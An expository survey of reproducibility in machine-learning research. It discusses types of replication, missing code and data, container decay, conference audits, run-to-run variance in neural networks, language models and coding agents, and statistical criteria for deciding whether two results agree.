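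Zech and colleagues (2018) trained models to detect pneumonia. The models reached AUCs of up to 0.931 on patients from the hospital systems that had supplied the training data, but did much worse on patients from other hospitals. They had partly learned to recognize the hospital, which the networks could identify with more than 99.95% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. Desai and colleagues call this a failed direct replication, although the definition requires an independent team and the original researchers ran the test themselves. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) would place such a failure under conceptual replicability, since the result depended on hidden features of how the data were produced.

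Desai and colleagues also recommend that, when repeat studies disagree, the higher type should generally take precedence. This advice is risky because a conceptual replication may fail when its new measure is poor, and it should not then overrule a careful reproduction. It may also succeed because of a flaw, such as a new data leak. In the suicide-risk case, the decisive evidence came from a reproduction, and no number of successful studies with other designs would have fixed the original experiment.

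### One comparison, one change at a time

Listing what changed in a replication is more informative than labelling it "direct" or "conceptual". FORRT's *Direct replication* recommends discussing the relevant differences between a replication and the original study instead of relying on a single definition. *Beyond Advocacy* (2026) does this for studies with human participants by rating the experiment, data, participants and analysis as identical, similar or different. According to *Replication Studies* (2026), a choice between "same" and "different" would be too coarse, because only some changes prevent a meaningful comparison with the original.

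Model comparisons have their own components, such as the data split and the random seed. Suppose researchers want to predict which adults will drop out of an online statistics course. They split data on 10,000 students, using 8,000 to train two models and the other 2,000 to test them. Model A, a neural network, gets an AUC of 0.80, and model B, a simpler baseline that also involves random choices in training, gets 0.77. The researchers trained each model once, with one seed, and published their data and code. They claim that A predicts dropout better than B.

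Each row of the table changes one component and keeps the others. "Failure" means that A no longer beats B.

| What changes | Kind of repeat study | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: the same code, data and seed on another computer | Reproduction | A's lead depends on the hardware or software versions |
| Seed: a different one | Reproduction | The first training run may have been lucky for A or unlucky for B |
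| Code: new programs written from the paper | Independent reproduction | One team's code contains an error, or the paper leaves out something important |
| Data split: a different 2,000 students for testing | Reproduction | A's lead depended on which students were in the test set |
| Data set: next year's students on the same course | Direct replication | The first result was chance, or the course or its students have changed |
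| Tuning: the same larger search for both models | Reproduction with a changed procedure | A won because its settings were better tuned, and B has caught up |
| Measure: the number of actual dropouts among the 100 test students ranked most at risk | Reproduction with a changed procedure | A ranks students better overall but does not find more of those most in need of help |
| Student population: teenagers taking an online course at school | Conceptual replication | The claim does not extend to these teenagers, though it may hold for adults |

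The first four changes should not matter if the claim is true, so a failure in any of these rows directly weakens the evidence for it. One failure may not be decisive, since a small lead can disappear by chance in a single run.

The tuning and measure rows are reproductions, but a failure should be interpreted as carefully as a failed conceptual replication. If A does worse on the new measure, its higher AUC is still correct, but the broader claim that A is better at finding students who need help fails. Even reanalysing the same data can change a conclusion. Derksen and Morawski describe a project in which 29 teams used one data set to investigate whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Most teams found a link, but some did not.

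In the two rows with new students, the second team retrains both models, because the claim is about which kind of model works better. It could instead apply the models trained on the adults to the teenagers, as Zech and colleagues did with other hospitals. That would test a different claim, that these particular trained models can be used elsewhere. Model A could fail this test and still be the better one after retraining.

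Changing one component at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, extra tuning may help B on a small course but make no difference on a large one. With eight components that can each stay the same or change, there are 256 possible studies, including the unchanged rerun, and no team will run them all. Changing everything at once, which Drummond's argument supports, gives the strongest support if A still wins, but if A loses, any of the eight changes could be the cause.

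A team that changes several things at once can still narrow down which change altered the result. Suppose it writes new code, tests both models on next year's students, and finds that B wins instead of A. It can then run the new code on the original 10,000 students. If A wins there, the new code is probably sound, and the new students more likely explain the different result. If B wins there too, the team should compare the two programs before drawing any conclusion about the students. Psychologists can't do this, because they can't retest the original participants as if the first procedure had never happened. Machine-learning researchers can do it only if the original data are still available, and they also need the original code to compare the programs.

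## Missing code, data and details

To repeat a model comparison, a team needs the code, the data, the settings of every model, the software environment (operating system, programming language and libraries) and a full description of the experiment, for the baselines as well as the new model. Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, therefore ask authors to share the exact data splits and the code for preparing the data, tuning the hyperparameters and running the baselines.

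### How each part goes missing

The paper itself may be incomplete. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers from their text. The four main obstacles he recalls are unclear notation, a missing step, mathematics left for the reader to finish, and missing hyperparameters or similar details. When such details were missing, he believed his program did what the paper described, but its results were very different.

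A paper may report a grid search for the learning rate, which means trying every value on a list, but leave out both the list and the chosen value. A second team then has to run its own search. If it tunes the baseline better than the first team did, the new model's lead over the baseline shrinks, and nobody can tell which team's tuning caused the difference.

Code can be partly missing too. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) describes a common compromise in which authors release a trained model and the code to run it, but not the code that trained it. A second team can then check the model's score but can't find out how the authors tuned the model or exactly which data they used. Published code may also differ from the experiment in the paper. Some authors raise a score by combining several models or averaging predictions over altered copies of each input, barely mention this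 in the paper, and leave it out of the code.

Most authors who share code put it in a repository, an online project folder, on GitHub, but the link in the paper may not lead readers to the code. A review, *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026), found links to private repositories and users' profile pages, and two repositories that contained no code. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention repositories still marked "code coming soon" after a year or more. Dead links seem to be a smaller problem. According to *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025), Escamilla and colleagues found that about 94% of the links they studied still worked. But a working link may lead to code that has changed since publication. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2025) surveys repositories linked from a decade of papers at ICML, a leading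 machine-learning conference, and notes that a visitor in 2025 sees only their current state.

Authors most often fail to document the software environment. Of the 380 repositories in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, 37.6% listed the libraries the code needs, and 21.6% gave version numbers. Among the 286 repositories whose code used randomness, 64.3% fixed the random seed.

### Code decay and containers

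Version numbers matter because libraries change. A renamed function will crash an old program that calls it, and a new default setting can change the program's results without causing an error. If a paper lists only the names of its libraries, a second team will usually install the current versions, which may not work with the old code or with each other.

A container packs a program with its whole software environment, so that the program can run on another computer without a separate installation. With Docker, the best-known container tool, authors can share an image or a Dockerfile. An image is a complete snapshot of the program, its libraries and its system files. A Dockerfile is a short list of instructions for building an image, such as "start from this version of Python, install these libraries, copy in this code".

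A Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building a software image, is easy to share but often downloads packages afresh, so the result depends on when somebody runs it. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) repeated 5,298 builds from GitHub projects, all of which had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still worked. Of the 1,096 rebuilt images that could be compared with the originals, only 70 contained the same version of every software package. The success rate was lower in *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026), where 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile produced an image, perhaps because the sample was not limited to builds known to have worked. Neither study focused on machine-learning experiments, but researchers use Docker for those too.

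Saving the finished image avoids having to rebuild it, if the image survives. Malka and colleagues knew where developers had stored 3,620 of the original images, but 2,079 of them were no longer accessible. An image also usually works on only one type of processor, and it preserves any errors in the code. It cannot provide a graphics card, a missing data set or a week of computing time.

Momeni, Sajid and Kiesel (2026), in *From Guidelines to Practice*, tested how much a ready-made environment helps the person using it. In each of 47 sessions, a participant tried to run one method from computational social science, such as a program that finds the topics in a set of texts. Some participants got the original instructions, some got instructions the researchers had improved, and a third group got improved instructions and an online environment with everything installed.

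| | Original instructions | Improved instructions | Improved instructions and ready-made environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 18 | 19 | 10 |
| Participants who finished | 72% | 84% | 90% |
| Errors per session | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Participants who could compare their output with a reference | 22% | 63% | 20% |

The differences in the share who finished could be due to chance, but the ready-made environment significantly reduced errors caused by the repository. More than a quarter of the first group failed even though Momeni and colleagues had checked beforehand that all the code worked. Nearly everyone in the ready-made environment got the program to run, but few could check the output (last row), partly because several methods came without a reference result.

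### The first audits

Researchers have measured the effect of missing material in two ways, by checking what papers document and by trying to repeat the work. In 2018, Gundersen and Kjensmo used the first method on 400 random papers from two large AI conferences. They recorded which of 20 items, such as the code, test data and hardware, each paper documented, and estimated from this that 26% of the research was reproducible. Raff objects that they defined reproducibility by these items without knowing whether documenting them helps anyone repeat the work.

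According to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026), Collberg and Proebsting looked at 601 computer-science papers and could run the code of 48.3%. They did not check whether the results matched.

Raff tried to reproduce the results of 255 papers from 1984 to 2017, writing all the code himself without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. Where a paper compared its method with others, at least 90% of the new method's rankings had to match. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%. Success was more common when a paper specified its hyperparameters and when he needed fewer readings to understand it. Newer papers were no more or less reproducible than older ones.

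The rate depends heavily on who tried to reproduce the papers and which papers he chose. Raff worked alone and picked papers that interested him, many of them for a software library he was writing. Some described methods that textbooks and lecture notes also explain. He never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster. One success took him four and a half years, on and off, and a less patient team would have recorded that paper as a failure.

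Raff also emailed authors about 50 of the papers. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%), but only 1 of the 24 whose authors didn't (4%). Hicsonmez and colleagues describe this as an increase from 63.5% to 85%, but the first figure covers all 255 papers and the second covers only the 26 whose authors replied. Raff often wrote because he needed missing information, so the 50 papers were probably harder to reproduce than average. He reproduced 139 of the other 205 (68%) without contacting anyone.

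The authors' help is not necessarily the only reason for the gap between 85% and 4%. Authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers or have sounder results, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. Replies very likely do help, since authors can supply the details that a paper leaves out. Measuring how much they help would require withholding the authors' answers from a random half of the attempts.

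### Reproducing papers with and without their code

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues compared papers that shared code and data with papers that shared only data. They chose the ten most cited experimental AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. Eight of the 30 required data or hardware that the team could not get. The team spent up to 40 hours trying to reproduce each of the other 22, without contacting the original authors.

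| What the authors shared | Papers | All completed experiments matched | Some matched | None matched | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The team fully or partly reproduced 86% of the papers with code and data and 33% of those with data alone. This count is lenient, since it includes a paper with code for which the team completed only one of ten experiments.

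The sample is also very small. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 49% to 97% for papers with code and from 15% to 58% for papers without it. Authors who share code may be more careful in other ways, and the time limit made papers without code harder to reproduce because the team had to write the programs first. Gundersen and colleagues cite a much lower success rate for shared code from Arvan, Pina and Parde, who tried to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data and succeeded with 25%. Gundersen and colleagues also report 32% for Collberg and Proebsting, lower than the 48.3% above, presumably because the two summaries use different cut-offs for success.

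The team recorded every problem it found. The most common, in 12 of the 22 papers, was an ambiguous description of the implementation. In five papers the data set available online did not match the one described, and in four the authors did not explain how they had split the data. The team reproduced none of these, but it at least partly reproduced four of the six papers with missing hyperparameters.

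Gundersen and colleagues conclude that documenting the data well matters more than documenting the code well, as long as researchers share the code. This is plausible, since readers can work out from the code what a program does but may not be able to tell which version of the data was used. But the evidence is weak. Messy code is a problem only in papers that share code, and the team reproduced nearly all of those anyway. The statistical analysis also covered 20 types of problem in only 22 papers, with no separate papers to test the results on.

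### The audit of educational data mining

Haim and colleagues became interested in audits when their own lab could not reproduce one of its earlier studies without help from the original author, who had left. In 2023 they published an audit of all 208 full papers, short papers and posters from the 2021 and 2022 EDM conferences. Trained undergraduates had 15 minutes to look for each paper's data and code. If they found both, they had six hours to reproduce the results, which meant getting exactly the published numbers from the original data and code.

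Only 12 papers, or 6%, had enough material for an attempt. Two of them failed during set-up. One needed a library that was no longer officially available, and the other required input values that its authors had not given. The remaining ten turned out as follows:

| Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|
| All results matched exactly | 1 |
| Most results matched, and the differences were within the margin of uncertainty | 2 |
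| Some results matched | 3 |
| The output was not in a form comparable with the paper | 3 |
| Conflicting library versions used up the six hours | 1 |

Nine of the ten programs needed repairs before they ran properly, and all nine relied on a library that the authors had not listed. Unset seeds explained the differences in the five papers whose results matched only partly or mostly. Some of those authors had seeded one random-number generator but forgotten another. Both faults are easy to prevent. In Python, "pip freeze" lists every installed library with its version, and setting a seed usually takes one line per generator.

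The team could not test 196 of the 208 papers at all, so one full success does not mean that the other 207 are wrong. Two models' scores can also change slightly between runs while the same model stays ahead.

The same group audited two sister conferences, LAK (learning analytics) and AIED (AI in education), for the same years. Švábenský, Flanagan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics*, summarize all three audits:

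| Conference | Open data | Data on request | Potentially reproducible | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAK | 5% | 2% | 2% | None |
| AIED | 13% | 4% | 7% | None |
| EDM | 15% | 5% | 6% | One fully, two mostly |

EDM's better result may come from a more lenient audit. Reviewers had only 15 minutes to reproduce each LAK paper, and the LAK and AIED audits counted an unlisted library or an unset random seed as a failure. Under those rules, at least nine of the ten EDM programs would have failed too.

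### How much researchers share now

Švábenský and colleagues examined the full and short papers from the EDM, AIED and LAK conferences from 2020 to 2024. Of 1,076 papers that could have used an open data set, 204 (19%) did. The share was 29.7% at EDM, 18.7% at AIED and 10.9% at LAK. The combined share rose from 14.8% in 2020 to 23.5% in 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant. Just under half of the papers that used open data also linked to their code, so about 9% of the 1,076 papers offered both, and nobody tested whether the code ran.

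The EDM figure is about twice that of Haim and colleagues, mainly because the newer survey leaves out posters. For 2021 and 2022, both teams counted 32 EDM papers with open data, out of 121 papers in the newer survey and 208 in the older one.

Švábenský and colleagues also tested offers to share data on request. They asked for 35 such data sets and received 18. Twelve of the other requests got no answer, even after a reminder. They also could not find a few data sets that Haim and colleagues had listed as public a few years earlier.

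AI researchers share more, but the measured rate depends on what counts as sharing:

| Source | Papers | What counts as shared code | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Paper2Code* (2025) | Three machine-learning conferences, 2024 | A GitHub link in the abstract | 19.5% |
| Hicsonmez and colleagues | Five machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, 2021–2025 | Publicly available code | 40–50% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Five AI conferences, 2024, experimental papers only | A link to code in the text | 69% |

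*Paper2Code*, which presents a system for generating code from papers, must miss many repositories because authors often put the link elsewhere. Coakley and colleagues had a language model read the papers and counted every link, including those to empty repositories. The middle figure is probably the most useful for someone who wants to run the code.

Coakley and colleagues analysed 56,800 papers and found that the share with both code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. But Hicsonmez and colleagues report a marked fall in code sharing in 2025 at all five conferences they studied, and at two of them the decline began in 2023.

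Coakley and colleagues also estimate that the share of reproducible papers rose from 28% to 64%. They did this without rerunning any papers, by applying the success rates of the 2024 audit (86% with code and data, 33% with data alone) to the number of papers in each group. For 2024 the calculation is 0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33%, or about 64%. This assumes that 22 famous papers from 2012 to 2016 are typical of tens of thousands of later ones. The rise in reproducibility is therefore a guess based on the rise in sharing, which is well established.

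### Why researchers do not share

Hicsonmez and colleagues hear three main excuses for not releasing code: the authors had no time to tidy it, the person who wrote it has left, or their company will not allow it. They reject the first because untidy code may mean unreliable results, and the second because preparing the code should be part of the job. On the third, they argue that withholding code protects a company's secret only briefly if the paper has enough detail for others to rebuild the method, and that a paper without that detail has little scientific value.

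Company secrecy is only part of the explanation. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in documentation over the whole decade between papers with and without an author from industry, and since 2018 the industry papers have more often been the better documented. Semmelrock and colleagues point to the pressure on academics to publish quickly, which leaves little time to prepare code for others.

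Haim and colleagues asked the EDM papers' authors about sharing their data and code. Ten said they could not share their data or would do so only on request. Six did not have the right to release it, three cited sensitive information about people, and one lacked the time. Only four authors were unable or unwilling to publish their code. Three said it contained references to sensitive data, and one had neither the time nor the motivation.

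Some of the missing material was available. Of the 13 authors who completed the survey, eight could provide their data, publicly or on request, but five of those eight had not mentioned this in their papers. Twelve could provide their code, but eight of them had not mentioned it. Only 13 authors responded, and people who share their work may be more willing to answer questions about it.

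## Random variation, and when two results agree

A second team that has all the original code, data and settings may still get different scores, because training a neural network involves chance. The team then has to decide whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

### Why the same program gives different scores

Some of the randomness is deliberate, and *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists the main sources. A network's weights start at random values because parts that started out identical would tend to learn the same thing. Training takes the examples in small batches and reshuffles them on each pass, which makes the network less likely to fit itself to one kind of example. Dropout is also random, and many programs randomly alter the training examples, for instance by mirroring photographs. Setting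 the seed fixes all of these choices.

Scores can differ even with a fixed seed, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 back to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) does thousands of small calculations in parallel, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) describes 1,000 training runs of one small network, all of which ended with different weights.

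These tiny differences grow, because each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Summers and Dinneen found in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) that variation from low-level GPU software can matter as much as a new set of starting weights. Even changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent led to substantial differences in performance.

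The effects of different sources of variation do not simply add together. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a run from the average) of a small language model's prediction error. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent, changing both would have given about 0.0105. Each measurement comes from only five runs, so all three are rough.

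Processors and library versions can affect the result by changing the rounding or the method of calculation. Some libraries time several methods at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which may not be the same one each time. Gundersen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program's result differed between two GPUs but was the same every time on each one.

Researchers can remove this variation, but doing so usually slows the computation. Pham and colleagues note that running everything in sequence on one processor thread would make training fully repeatable, but many models would take months or years to train. For the small network with 1,000 runs, a repeatable version of the calculation took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that makes the main calculations of a finished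 language model give identical results on different types of GPU.

### How much scores vary

Pham and colleagues trained LeNet5, a convolutional network from LeCun's 1998 paper on handwritten digits, 16 times with identical settings. Its accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. Most of this range is due to four runs that barely learned and scored below 20%. Without such failures, the largest difference between identical runs was 10.8 percentage points, for a related network.

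They also trained a larger image-recognition network 16 times with every seed fixed. Accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%, purely because of parallel calculation and the libraries' choice of methods. Another paper had reported an improvement of 0.8 points over the same network, much less than this 2.9-point spread. Only about a fifth of 225 papers that trained such models measured the variation with repeated runs.

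In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings but different random seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of two different algorithms. Raff and colleagues recount that the seed and the scale of the rewards significantly changed the apparent size of the improvements in recent papers.

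Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, found that the model that performs best with one random seed often loses with another, especially on simpler data sets. A program can therefore repeat its numbers exactly even when the finding based on them does not recur. Fixing the seed makes the numbers repeat in those EDM papers whose numbers would not otherwise do so, but it does not show that the better model won.

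One such reversal involved two programs for finding names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. Coakley and Gundersen (2026) recount in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* that researchers reran both with many random seeds, and the program with the lower published score generally did better.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, compared sources of variation on five tasks, including image recognition and text classification. They changed one source at a time, using 200 seeds for each. Drawing a different sample of the data for training and testing had the largest effect. Changing the initial weights or the data order generally caused less than half as much variance. Repeating the automatic hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as changing the initial weights. The total variation was about as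 large as the individual improvements reported on these tasks.

### Variation in language models

A large language model's scores can vary even if nobody retrains it. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers often set its "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most probable token, which should make it always give the same answer. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested this with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and number of questions processed together. When one 7-billion-parameter model used BF16, a common 16-bit number format, its accuracy on the 30 competition mathematics problems in AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points. With 32-bit numbers, which need much less rounding, its accuracy was the same in all 12 settings.

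Rounding can change an answer when two tokens are almost equally probable. In one example, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have" instead, and the rest of the answer then differed too.

Small tests make the problem worse, since one question on AIME'24 is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) recommend at least ten runs for small tests, and they used ten to re-examine published improvements on AIME'24. Open-RS1 belongs to a family of models whose makers had reported large gains over the DeepSeek model they started from, but it averaged 28.9%, compared with 28.7% for the DeepSeek model. DeepScaleR, which started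 from the same DeepSeek model, reached 37.0%, and its improvement also held up on other tests.

Results also vary between runs for agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software problems. The best and worst runs of the same agent with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Many papers report improvements of two or three points from a single run.

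In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a program that predicts flight delays and asked them to improve it. They ran six combinations of agent and language model 52 times each and scored the resulting programs by AUC. The six averages spanned 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation within one combination (0.0107). When they compared two agents using the same language model, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each.

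Training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so there are fewer measurements of how much results vary between runs, and those measurements differ widely. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text for training, with five seeds for each. The worst run with one method beat the best run with the other, so comparing any single pair of runs would have given the same winner. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), a training method improved the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with all three seeds, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed affected a 35-billion-parameter model's accuracy more than any change to data or method in the study. Large models are therefore not reliably more stable. One run per method is enough only if the gap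 between the methods is much larger than the variation within each.

### How often the wrong model wins

If researchers know the gap and the variation, they can calculate how often chance will reverse the winner. Suppose model A's true average AUC is 0.005 higher than model B's, and each model's runs have a standard deviation of 0.006. Assume also that the runs are independent and follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If d is the true gap, s the standard deviation and n the number of runs of each model, then

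P(B comes out ahead) = Φ(−d / (s√(2/n)))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The standard deviation of the measured gap is s√(2/n). It contains a 2 because both models' results vary, and it shrinks as n grows because averaging cancels out some of the random variation.

With one run each, the measured gap has a standard deviation of 0.006 × √2, or about 0.0085, which is larger than the true gap. The formula gives a probability of Φ(−0.59), or 28%, that a study names the wrong winner. Two single-run studies name the same winner if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is 0.72² + 0.28², or about 60%, compared with 50% if each winner were chosen by coin toss.

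| Runs of each model | B comes out ahead | Two such studies name the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 60% |
| 3 | 15% | 74% |
| 5 | 9% | 83% |
| 10 | 3% | 94% |

In the flight-delay experiment, switching to a larger language model raised the average AUC by 0.0091, and the standard deviation was about 0.0104. From these figures, the formula predicts that the smaller model would win 27% of single-run comparisons. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that it won 28%.

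If AKT and DKT varied from run to run as much as A and B do, AKT's lead of 0.031 on ASSISTments2009 would almost never reverse, but its lead of 0.001 on ASSISTments2015 would reverse in about 45% of single-run comparisons.

Results from repeated runs do not always follow a bell curve. Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 image-recognition and forecasting experiments with 100 seeds each. Of the 94 forecasting distributions they tested, 59 deviated significantly from a bell curve, and forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image models. When bad runs are this common, the average of a few runs can mislead, so reporting every run is safer.

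### Why more seeds do not cover the test data

Running more seeds removes only the random variation from training. If A and B are always tested on the same 2,000 students, a thousand seeds will show very precisely which model does better on them, but A's lead may still depend on which students were chosen. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across three seeds. It warns against using them to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test questions is the main source of uncertainty.

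To include this uncertainty, let t be the standard deviation of the true gap from one set of test students to another. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of √(t² + 2s²/n). More runs shrink the second term but not t. If t is 0.004, a comparison with ten runs of each model picks the wrong winner 15% of the time instead of 3%, and no number of runs can bring this below about 11%. Two studies that use the same test students share the error from that choice of students, so they may agree with each other and both be wrong about students in general.

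If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard deviation of its accuracy is about √(p(1 − p)/n). Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula matched their measurements reasonably well. A model that scores 30% has a standard deviation of 8.4 points on a 30-question test and about one point on a 2,000-question test. The gap between two models usually varies less than this, because both answer the same questions and benefit from the same easy ones.

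Some of the variation between seeds may come from the limited test data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) concludes that repeated runs of standard image-recognition training differ mainly in which individual images they get wrong. The run with the highest test score may therefore do no better than the others on new images.

Bouthillier and colleagues recommend repeatedly drawing new training and test sets from the available data instead of relying on one fixed test set. They also recommend varying as many other factors as possible, including the initial weights and the hyperparameter search. If the data split and the hyperparameters stay fixed, every run shares the chance effects of those choices, and averaging cannot remove them. Varying more factors brought the team closer to the ideal estimate with about one fifty-first of the computation.

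Resampling cannot replace new data, because all the samples come from the same source. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested their programs on a million flights, so the sampling uncertainty was only about 0.0005. On flights from the following year, the same programs kept only a third of their improvement over the starting program.

### Criteria for agreement

Researchers use several criteria to decide whether a repeat study agrees with the original, and the choice can determine the verdict. Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.800 for model A and 0.795 for model B, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.010. Two teams repeat the comparison:

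| Criterion | Team 1: A 0.770, B 0.765 | Team 2: A 0.794, B 0.799 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical numbers | No | No |
| Within 10% of the original scores | Yes | Yes |
| Inside the original confidence intervals | No | Yes |
| Same ranking | Yes | No |
| Same conclusion, that A is better | Yes, if chance does not explain the gap | No |

Team 2's scores are closer to the original ones, but only Team 1's result supports the claim that A is better.

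A team that reruns the original code with the same seed on the same kind of machine can reasonably expect identical numbers. If the numbers differ, something in the set-up is different. This standard is far too strict for new code or new data.

A 10% tolerance is far too lenient for comparing models. Raff used it only when he found nothing better to check in a paper's claims and rankings. For an AUC of 0.800, it allows anything from 0.72 to 0.88, a range several times wider than the gap between most competing models. A looser standard can make sense for other claims. For a claimed 700-fold speed-up, Raff accepted a 300-fold one, because such figures depend heavily on how efficient the code is.

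Confidence intervals account for uncertainty, but researchers often misread them. If two studies are equally precise and measure exactly the same thing, the second result will fall inside the first study's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, because the second result varies too. A very imprecise study also has a wide interval, which makes it easier for a repeat result to fall inside. With ten runs of each model, the example in the previous table gives an interval for the gap of about 0.005 ± 0.005, so a repeat study that found almost no gap would still fall inside it. A better test is whether the difference between the two studies' gaps is larger than their combined uncertainty.

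The ranking is closer to the conclusion of a comparison study, but a ranking alone does not distinguish a lead of 0.0001 from a lead of 0.1. When many models have similar scores, some will change places by chance. Raff's 90% threshold for rankings allows for this.

Agreement on the conclusion matters most and requires the most judgement. Gundersen and colleagues discuss a reproduction in which Di Nunzio and Minzoni used the original code and data but got a score almost two points away from the published one. Readers could not tell from the report whether this score supported the original conclusion.

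Checking whether both studies found a statistically significant difference, as some researchers do, is a poor test of agreement. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a common rule for planning experiments, under which each model needs about 16s²/d² runs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap d at the 5% significance level, where s is the standard deviation across runs. For models A and B this comes to 23 runs. With ten runs each, fewer than half of all studies would find A significantly better. The same model would come out ahead in two such studies 94% of the time, yet about half the time only one of the two would find a significant difference.

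Bouthillier and colleagues propose a criterion based on the probability that A beats B in a single run. In the example, that probability is 72%. Researchers can then decide whether winning 72% of the time is a large enough improvement, which they can't learn from a significance test.

### The region of practical equivalence

A region of practical equivalence is a range of differences that researchers agree in advance to treat as a tie. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon, 2017) suggested treating two classifiers as equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. If all the plausible values of the true difference lie outside the region, one model is better by a margin that matters. If all of them lie inside, the models are practically equivalent. If only some do, the result is inconclusive.

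A team that considers AUC differences below 0.01 unimportant would set the region at −0.01 to 0.01. After 23 runs of each model, the 95% interval for A's lead would typically run from about 0.0015 to 0.0085. A is significantly better, because the interval excludes zero, but the models are equivalent for this team's purposes. If a second study found B slightly ahead, both results would still support the conclusion that the choice between the models hardly matters.

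The limits within which two results count as tied depend on what people use the model for. A small improvement may be worthwhile for software with millions of users but make no difference to a teacher who can contact only ten students. Researchers also need to set the limits before they see the results, since widening them afterwards can make a worse result count as a tie.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test set

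When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the replication failed if judged by the models' scores but succeeded if judged by their rankings. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) collected new photographs, following the original selection and labelling procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them without retraining. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. Gundersen and colleagues cite this result as evidence that models generalize poorly even to new data from the same source.

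Models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones too, by a slightly larger margin, although some models with similar scores changed places. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the lower scores, that researchers had gradually fitted their models to the old test set over years of use. If they had, much of the later models' lead should have disappeared on the new photographs.

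Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the new photographs to the old ones. The team had asked several people whether each photograph fitted its label, and matched photographs by the share who said yes. With so few people per photograph, an unclear picture could get a high share by luck. Unclear pictures were more common among the new candidates than in ImageNet, so more of them got into the new test set this way, making it harder than it appeared. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain about 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop.

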